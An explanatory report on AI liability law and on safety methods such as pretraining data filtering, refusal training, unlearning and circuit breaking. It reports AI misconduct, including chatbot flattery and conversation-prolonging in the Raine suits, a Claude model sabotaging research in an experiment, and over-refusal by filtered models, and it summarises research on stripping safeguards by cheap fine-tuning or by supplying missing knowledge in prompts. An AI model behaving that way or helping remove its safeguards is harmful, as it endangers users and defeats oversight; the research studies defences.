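Warnings can still help a company defend itself. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case over false statements ChatGPT made about a radio host, the court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge also relied on OpenAI's work to reduce such errors, and refused to hold the company liable merely for running a system that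 makes mistakes, since that would be strict liability. The host, Walters, had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. The case therefore gives little support to a company that warns users instead of fixing its model, especially when someone has been physically hurt.

A warning to users can't protect people who never see it, such as the victims of a fraud or an engineered virus. Warnings are more useful to deployers. If a developer tells a pharmacy that its model is unreliable on children's doses, the pharmacy can add a dose table or buy another model.

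Under the Restatement, the duty to warn can also continue after a sale, once the seller knows or should know that its product poses a substantial risk. Sharkey concludes that testing a model before release doesn't entitle developers to ignore dangers that emerge in use. This duty matters especially for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the copies but can still publish a warning.

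Companies can undermine their warnings by advertising their products as safe. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. The main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Models inside other companies' products

A deployer's product usually contains a model that another company developed, so it matters when that developer is liable for the finished product. Under the Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective. For example, a company that sells a valve with no defects isn't responsible merely because a customer fits it to the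 wrong boiler.

In the pharmacy case, the developer would argue that it had sold a sound general-purpose model and that the pharmacy had failed to check the doses. That defence would be weaker if the developer's engineers had helped build the chatbot. It would also be weaker if the model was unreasonably unreliable on doses in every product, because the model itself might then be defective. Hazardous knowledge about viruses is an even clearer case of a defect in the model, because the pharmacy didn't put it there and can't remove it from the weights.

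Sharkey would sometimes go further and hold developers responsible for what others add. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), which concerned turbines that became dangerous once somebody added parts containing asbestos. The US Supreme Court held that the turbines' manufacturer could have a duty to warn about the finished machines, partly because it was often better placed to do so than the maker of the parts. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might similarly have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material.

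The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because *DeVries* was a maritime case and the Court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part. An image generator does not need abusive images to work. The better argument for Sharkey's conclusion is that the misuse is foreseeable and the developer can make it harder.

Changes to a product can also relieve its manufacturer of liability. Under the 1965 Restatement, strict liability applied only if the product reached the user without substantial change. Many courts still allow some version of this defence, though they often ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) thinks a developer has a stronger argument that a harm was unforeseeable if someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently.

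A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about a product's dangers even after someone else has modified it. In *Liriano v. Hobart*, a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the safety guard. New York's highest court held in 1998 that the manufacturer might still have had a duty to warn people about using the grinder without the guard, even where the change ruled out a design claim. Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, later upheld the verdict against the manufacturer.

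Stripping the refusal training from an open-weight model is much like removing the safety guard from a machine. Developers know that people do it. If a court treats the change as foreseeable, a plaintiff can argue that the developer should have chosen a safeguard that was harder to remove, and tamper resistance becomes part of reasonable design.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users create and talk to fictional characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. Among other things, she blamed the characters' human-like manner, the app's failure to confirm users' ages, and the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content.

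The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of it proceed. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents the decision as a significant step because courts had traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product.

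The distinction between an app and its ideas comes from older cases about books. In one that Sharkey discusses, people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court rejected their product liability claim because the book's contents were "pure thought and expression", although other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. For AI, the distinction between products and ideas may favour plaintiffs who blame a missing age check or classifier over those who argue that the developer should have removed certain texts from the training data, which is closer to a complaint about ideas.

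Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, which would leave both questions undecided. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case, still listed it as active in an entry dated 18 February, perhaps because the settlement was not yet final.

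Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, while a California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products. The California court still let negligence claims continue.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

That disagreement bears on the lawsuit Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their claims as strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and unfair competition. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says their strict liability claims rely on what an ordinary customer would expect.

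Some of their allegations concern training and instructions. They say that OpenAI made GPT-4o agreeable and human-like to keep people talking, and that it told the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text but only to take extra care with requests about suicide. If so, OpenAI already had a firmer response that it could have used for requests about suicide.

They also blame safeguards that weakened during long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safety training could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A test made up of single questions would miss this problem.

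Finally, the Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations. If they can prove this, it may be their strongest design claim. OpenAI had already paid for the detector, so the alternative design would only have needed to connect it to a response, such as ending the conversation or alerting a person. The main remaining drawback would be false alarms, which could be serious if they cut off people seeking help.

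OpenAI denies liability. In its answer to the complaint, it said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on mental health, and built in safeguards. It also said Adam had a pre-existing mental illness and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Ramakrishnan observes that developers in such cases argue that they took reasonable precautions. He found none who argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

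On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raines' suit with 11 others and paused them all, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over. The Raines had opposed coordination. The plaintiffs who requested it blamed ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its human-like manner, its flattery, its efforts to prolong conversations and its constant availability. All of these concern fine-tuning or the surrounding product, not what the filter left in the pretraining data.

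By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The February order settled only how the courts would handle the cases. There is no known ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused Adam's death.

### Product liability or negligence

Sharkey thinks product liability law fits AI because that law developed in response to new technologies. In 1916 a New York court let an injured driver sue the carmaker Buick even though he had bought his car from a dealer. Later, as mass production spread, judges made manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods that consumers could not inspect. According to Sharkey, judges explicitly justified such expansions of liability by the need to prevent harm, using the reasoning behind Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider.

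Sharkey would apply the same reasoning to the dispute over whether software is a product. She wants courts to identify the party best able to prevent the harm and worry less about whether software is tangible. In Florida, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver sued the company, claiming that its app required drivers to take their eyes off the road. The court allowed a product liability claim, partly because Lyft was best placed to control the app's risks. Sharkey also expects lawsuits to give regulators useful information about risks, though Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits will discourage companies from looking for them.

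Her approach gives a good reason to let a case against a developer proceed. But a court that has identified Lyft as the right defendant still needs a standard, such as the risk-utility test, to decide whether the app was safe enough.

Choi prefers negligence because it directs attention to the people who collect the data, train the model and test it. He worries that treating a model as a finished product encourages companies to release it and disclaim responsibility for what happens next. Many AI systems are never finished, since people keep adjusting them.

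Under the usual standard of reasonable care, a developer can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors are equally careless, but it doesn't have to act on every new research result. Choi suggests that customary care, the standard for doctors, might fit AI better as long as experts disagree about good practice. A developer would then avoid liability if it followed an established school of thought. This seems too lenient for data filtering. If enough respectable developers decided not to filter, victims would have no claim even where filtering was cheap and effective.

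Ramakrishnan argues for negligence largely because product liability doesn't cover some harms. Product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, and there is none if a thief steals the weights from a careless developer or a company's internal model injures someone. There is probably none when someone publishes weights with no commercial motive, though a release meant to attract business is a closer case. The ordinary duty of reasonable care can apply in all of these situations.

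Design defect claims also fit poorly when the alleged harm comes from employees' decisions. Edelson (2026), the Raines' law firm, describes complaints over a mass shooting in Canada. The complaints allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the police about the future attacker and only deactivated the account, and that the attacker then opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police. Any detector involved may have worked perfectly, so negligence fits the accusation better than a design defect.

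A negligence claim can be difficult because the victim has to prove that the careless act caused the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have fixed it. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a drug overdose case in which Calabresi ruled that a jury could infer causation if a negligent act made a particular kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened. Ramakrishnan would also let a case reach the jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a serious crime or plainly violated legitimate expectations of safety.

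For most decisions about filters, refusal training and built-in classifiers, the choice between negligence and product liability matters less than the debate suggests, because the risk-utility test already resembles negligence. The choice matters more for production errors, where product liability is strict, and for monitoring by employees, which only negligence clearly covers. Plaintiffs can often bring both claims, as the Raines have done, but they can't always win one without the other. A California court has held that a jury can't find a car's design free of defects and also find the manufacturer negligent in designing it.

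### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products generally remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product.

A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test covers manufacturing, design and warnings, so a victim doesn't have to show which kind of defect a leak in a data filter is. Courts consider the product's presentation and instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a safety classifier is, they also consider whether it failed to do so. The victim doesn't have to identify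 a reasonable alternative design, although one would presumably help. A product isn't defective merely because a better one comes out later.

Courts normally judge a product as it was when it reached the market. But if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by being able to supply updates, courts consider its safety up to the moment that control ends. The provider of a hosted model therefore can't escape liability by showing that the model was safe at launch if the provider later failed to supply a necessary safety update. This rule is harder to apply to open-weight models. The developer can publish an update but can't install it on other people's computers, and courts will have to decide how much control the developer still has.

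Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market takes on a manufacturer's liability. If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new hazard. The modifier can avoid liability for a defect in a part the modification didn't affect. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, unless the whole product's design caused the defect.

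The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the result, so a volunteer who publishes a small model may owe nothing, while a pharmacy that builds a chatbot on it can be liable for a wrong dose.

The rules on evidence could matter as much as the definition of a defect. Once a victim has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

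Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The victim then need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, and the company can try to disprove it. In a case like the Raines', a family could ask for records of what the classifier had flagged and how the company had responded, without first explaining how the model worked.

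In most member states, a manufacturer's defences include proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. Somebody who loses her savings to a fraudster's chatbot-written emails would have to rely on other national laws.

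## Filtering the training data

A plaintiff who argues that a developer should have filtered its training data has to show that filtering would have worked and what it would have cost. Large developers publish very little about their filters, so the best evidence comes from researchers who train smaller models with and without filtering and compare the results.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most thorough of these experiments in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model without knowledge of biological weapons but otherwise normal. To avoid handling dangerous material, they instead used knowledge that experts consider related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, such as which modified viruses are best at carrying genes into cells.

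### A word list and a classifier

The filter had to search more than 400 million documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models. To reduce the computation needed, the researchers started with a simple word search.

The researchers had a language model pick out the technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had marked as related to biological threats. They then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178, including "coronaviruses" and "microcephaly" (an unusually small head, which the Zika virus can cause in babies).

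Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the total, stay in the training data. A classifier then reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained this classifier, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents. It can keep a news story about hospital funding that mentions two viruses and discard a paper on how one of them spreads.

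Running the whole filter took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of $4 an hour per chip, this would cost about $11,500. Building and running the filter added 0.83% to the computing needed to train a model.

A developer can also skip the classifier and discard everything the word search flags. The researchers tried filtering with and without the classifier. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

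### What the filtered models didn't know

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the models trained on filtered data, some of the remaining documents were repeated so that every model got the same amount of training.

The models' knowledge was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this subject. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the choices together and instead checks which answer it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

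| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list and classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat-related biology, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Threat-related biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the choices were shown, perhaps partly because they could still use clues in the wording. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

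These were weak models, though. Even the unfiltered one got fewer than half the questions right, so there was little knowledge to remove. Anthropic has tried filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities. That is a real reduction, but most of the measured harmful ability remained.

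### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents loses useful text when only a sentence or two is a problem, and it can miss a dangerous sentence in a document that is mostly about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that works on single tokens. Because their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, they instead tried to remove knowledge of medicine while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

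To label the tokens, the researchers identified signals inside an existing language model that respond to medical text. They marked the tokens that triggered those signals and trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. During pretraining, they either let the new model read the marked tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced the tokens with a placeholder so that the model never saw them. Replacing the tokens removed more medical knowledge.

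They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. If it takes an amount of computing C to train the filtered model, and an unfiltered model needs only C′ to predict medical text equally well, then

slowdown = C / C′

For the largest models, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens caused one of more than 7,000 times. The token-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model that had received less than one seven-thousandth of the training. Models learn fastest at the start of training, so the gap in ability was smaller than the gap in training, but it was still large. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model's answer to a question about bone cysts described them as a type of bacteria. Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects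 further from medicine.

The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Most tamper-resistant, and cheap to undo

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their models on about 24,000 threat-related papers. They trained on the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout the attack. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best competing methods.

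Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Researchers use these models in biotechnology, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release the models' weights, and some have removed viral data from the training set as a precaution.

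Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Both kinds improved about equally on other proteins.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out. The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning smaller models cost less. The researchers also estimated that one run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Somebody with suitable data could therefore reverse the filtering for under $100.

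Yet the same paper describes strict data filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard anyone has developed for open-weight models. That description compares filtering with other safeguards, while the earlier statement compares it with an attacker's budget. At $50 for 10,000 steps, undoing an ordinary safeguard in 300 steps would cost $1.50. Filtering makes the attack about 33 times as expensive, but $50 will deter hardly anyone who knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands.

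How filtering compares with other safeguards depends on how researchers measure recovery of the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford counted how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At their largest model size, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing token removal took 13 times as much. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a similar measure on a model with about a billion parameters and undid document filtering with 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book.

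This is probably an easier target than the one O'Brien and colleagues set, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, while answering questions about viruses requires facts. Still, the results cast doubt on 10,000 steps as a general measure of how much further training a filter can withstand.

Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the discarded medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This raised the amount of text needed to undo the safeguard about 20-fold, to 2.1 million tokens, with little harm to general ability. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, but this often made the models better at the threat-related questions.

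Twenty short books' worth of training text is still not much of an obstacle to recovering the filtered knowledge. The cost of computing may become one for much larger models, since recovery cost more as model size increased in the protein experiments, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a leading model.

### Getting the data

All of these attacks started with documents on the subject the filter was meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection that experts had chosen to represent that subject. An attacker wouldn't normally have a collection like this.

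Creating that collection, similar ones for other subjects and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help to assemble the data. If so, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, because few people know enough to recognise it.

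This may not stop a determined group. The biology papers in the collection came from PubMed, a public archive, so the money went largely into choosing and organising material that anyone could find. Nobody knows how carefully an attacker has to choose, and a sloppy collection might work nearly as well. Only one group has to succeed, because it can share the retrained model.

Training data for protein models is already easy to get, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding it out of their estimate. But they found that their models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to predict its proteins well, and didn't learn this readily from other families. Restricting access to new data on a few dangerous families might therefore limit how well models can predict those families' proteins.

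That would add a party to the search for the least cost avoider. A laboratory or database that holds unpublished sequences can't control what developers do with public data, but it may be able to prevent a filter's reversal at lower cost than any developer can. Developers have a similar responsibility for the documents their filters reject, because an attacker would want them. O'Brien and colleagues kept the documents they filtered out private.

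### Giving the model the missing page

An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the information it never learned in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

Filtering worked better with a second safeguard called circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtered models with this extra training mostly failed the questions even when they were given the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the summaries.

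This weakness may matter less than it seems, since someone who has the right paper can read it without a model's help. It matters more if the reader can't understand the paper and the model can explain it, or if the model has a search tool and finds the paper itself. If the model is hosted, a classifier can inspect the document. Rathi and Radford expect a filtered model to need more visible reasoning on the missing subject, which would also give a classifier more text to inspect.

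A provider could even make use of the weakness by running one filtered model for everybody and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted researchers.

### Lost knowledge and late mistakes

Without some arrangement of that kind, vaccine researchers lose the same knowledge as attackers. The general tests above might not show this loss, because a model can do well on school biology and everyday reasoning while giving poor answers to the few hundred specialists who need to know about one family of viruses. The word list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and if the 44% figure applies to them, more than half were harmless.

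A developer that finds it has removed too much can train the missing material back in. Rathi and Radford found this fairly efficient, and suggest that a company could offer the restored model to trusted users and the filtered one to everybody else. Filters that are easy for an attacker to reverse are also easy for the developer to reverse, which is useful here.

The opposite mistake, failing to filter out an important set of documents, is much worse. A developer that discovers this after pretraining can try unlearning, which is easy to undo, or pretrain the model again. At $4 an hour per chip, pretraining gpt-oss-120b again would cost about $8.4 million. Retraining a leading model would cost far more, and the new version would arrive months late.

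So a developer unsure about a document has a reason to leave it out, at least if the developer can restore the knowledge later for the people who need it. This reasoning is weaker for an open-weight model, because whatever the developer restores becomes available to everyone.

### Toxic text and refusals

Filtering works less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to otherwise clean training data. The more 4chan text they added, the more toxic the pretrained model became. But when they steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text ended up less toxic. This is probably because a model trained on a lot of abuse represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress.

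Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also worried about losing useful information, so in *Safety Pretraining* they rewrote harmful text instead of deleting it. For example, a web page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Together with examples of refusals, warning tags and a method of steering the model's answers, the rewriting reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rewriting.

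Filtering out dangerous knowledge could backfire if a model needs to have learned about a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

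The researchers suspect that the token-filtered model had only learned to recognise unfamiliar words, which is enough for a blanket refusal but not for fine distinctions. Filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to teach them to discuss one and refuse the other.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits all these results. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency to be rude or go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can pick it up almost anywhere in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. By this reasoning, a filter might have kept a model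 from learning virology but would have done little about the flattery the ChatGPT plaintiffs complain of.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer can also let the model learn the dangerous subject but store it in parameters that can be deleted later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside a small share of a model's parameters for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only those parameters could change. On some of the other articles, they switched the biology parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the biology parameters to zero.

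The main advantage of this method is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise, unlabelled biology text tends to change them more than the rest of the model, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from documents the labels missed. A filter can't remove what the model learns from documents it misses. The method made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a strict filter and seven times as many as for unlearning.

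In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could keep the virology module for vetted laboratories and delete it from the public version. With filtering, the developer would have to pretrain a separate model for each version. The modular models closely matched the performance of filtered ones at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers left half the training data unlabelled, the modular model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

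If a harmful skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them by any method. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether their modules would stay separate after the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. They expect that developers may not want the extra complexity.

### Detection, evasion, cost and control

A filter can detect what a text is about but not what someone will use it for, and it needs accurate labels to detect the subject. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more useful text. Someone also has to choose which subjects to remove, but Tse and colleagues note that researchers haven't established which training content leads to which capabilities. Filtering therefore suits subjects that experts can define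 in advance and most users don't need.

How easily someone can evade the filter depends on whether the developer releases the weights. An attacker using a hosted model usually has to supply the missing information in a prompt, where the provider can see it. With open weights, an attacker can retrain the model privately for the price of computing and data. The earlier hypothetical comparison assumed that filtering prevents 45% of the harm from an open-weight model, which would be too optimistic if retrained copies became easy to find. But with the other figures unchanged, filtering would remain the best single choice as long as it prevented more than 18% of the harm.

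The computing cost of filtering is a weak excuse for not doing it. At 1% of the cost of a model that takes hundreds of millions of dollars to build, filtering would cost a few million, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that share may fall as models get larger. A developer that chose not to filter could better defend its decision by pointing to the research and other legitimate uses that a filter would have damaged.

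Only the developer can filter the pretraining data, and outsiders have great difficulty checking how well it did. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, says the big companies have the resources for this work but reveal little about their pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. Several have mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that said precisely what it had removed or how it had tested the result. A pharmacy choosing between two models can't tell which one's training data was filtered better, so it has no good way to reward the developer that took more care.

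## Fine-tuning a model to behave safely

Because data filtering does little about tendencies such as flattery, developers mostly deal with them by fine-tuning.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually starts with example conversations. Somebody who asks how to make a virus spread more easily gets a polite refusal, while somebody who asks how flu vaccines work gets a full answer. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write responses like these.

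Nobody can write an example for every possible question, so the developer also collects preferences. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Another AI system can do the picking instead, following a set of written principles. The developer then uses thousands of these choices to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual method, if answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the chance that the grader would prefer A is

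1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%.

Finally, the model writes answers to many requests, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Errors in the scoring therefore carry over into the model's answers. If the graders preferred a refusal whenever a question mentioned a virus, the model will probably refuse questions about vaccines too.

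### A thin layer over existing knowledge

Refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in O'Brien and colleagues' study of data filtering, call the usual result of fine-tuning a "wrapper", meaning a minimal change on top of abilities that remain intact and that a little more training can revive.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a related account in which a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If that is right, the other characters are probably still available. An experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this account. The researchers put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into a story in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and it behaved much worse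 when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

This would explain why refusal training is cheap and easy to undo. A model that can already imitate a careful assistant needs relatively few examples to start or stop behaving like one.

### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. In the simplest version, the developer trains the model to become worse at predicting text about the dangerous subject, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

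Circuit breaking changes how the model processes the subject internally. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The developer collects some harmless text and some dangerous text, then trains the model to reduce the sum of two quantities:

(change in activations on harmless text) + (similarity between old and new activations on dangerous text)

The first part keeps the model working normally on harmless text. The second falls to zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, a change that scrambles the information the model would need for a useful answer. O'Brien and colleagues did this with small sets of extra parameters at six of the model's layers. They also tested it with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the activations to provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway. The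 combination did about as well overall as the first method alone, but tended to resist some hostile prompts better.

Both methods do more than train the model to refuse, but like other safeguards added after pretraining, they usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. Much of the knowledge therefore seems to remain in the model in a form it can't readily use.

That may be good enough for a hosted model whose provider doesn't let customers fine-tune it. Someone who tricks the model into answering will get a poor answer and can't train the knowledge back in. If the weights are open, these methods add little protection against anyone who knows how to fine-tune.

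### Judging the request

Unlike a data filter, a fine-tuned model can base its answer on the question, the rest of the conversation and any system prompt. When a biology student asks which mutations help bird flu spread between mammals, the model can explain the general idea and leave out the laboratory details. If the student wrote earlier that he wanted to make his neighbours ill, the model can refuse to answer. A pharmacy can use the system prompt to tell the model that its users are members of the public, so that it takes more care with doses.

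The model can't verify most of its input, though, such as a user's claim to be a nurse. It also has access only to its own conversations, so it may not detect a plan that someone has divided among several accounts.

Safety training can also weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged after Adam Raine's death. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training covers a situation poorly. Safety training may cover a conversation with hundreds of messages poorly if most of its examples were short. In that case, the developer could add long conversations to its training and tests, and a plaintiff could propose this as a reasonable alternative design.

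Users notice over-refusal, so the developer can find out and correct the training. But a deployer whose customers keep getting pointless refusals may do its own fine-tuning to remove them, and lose some useful refusals too.

Fine-tuning a model to correct unsafe behavior doesn't take much computing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each training run took about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 chip, which would cost a few dollars. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so a developer may be able to test methods on a small model first.

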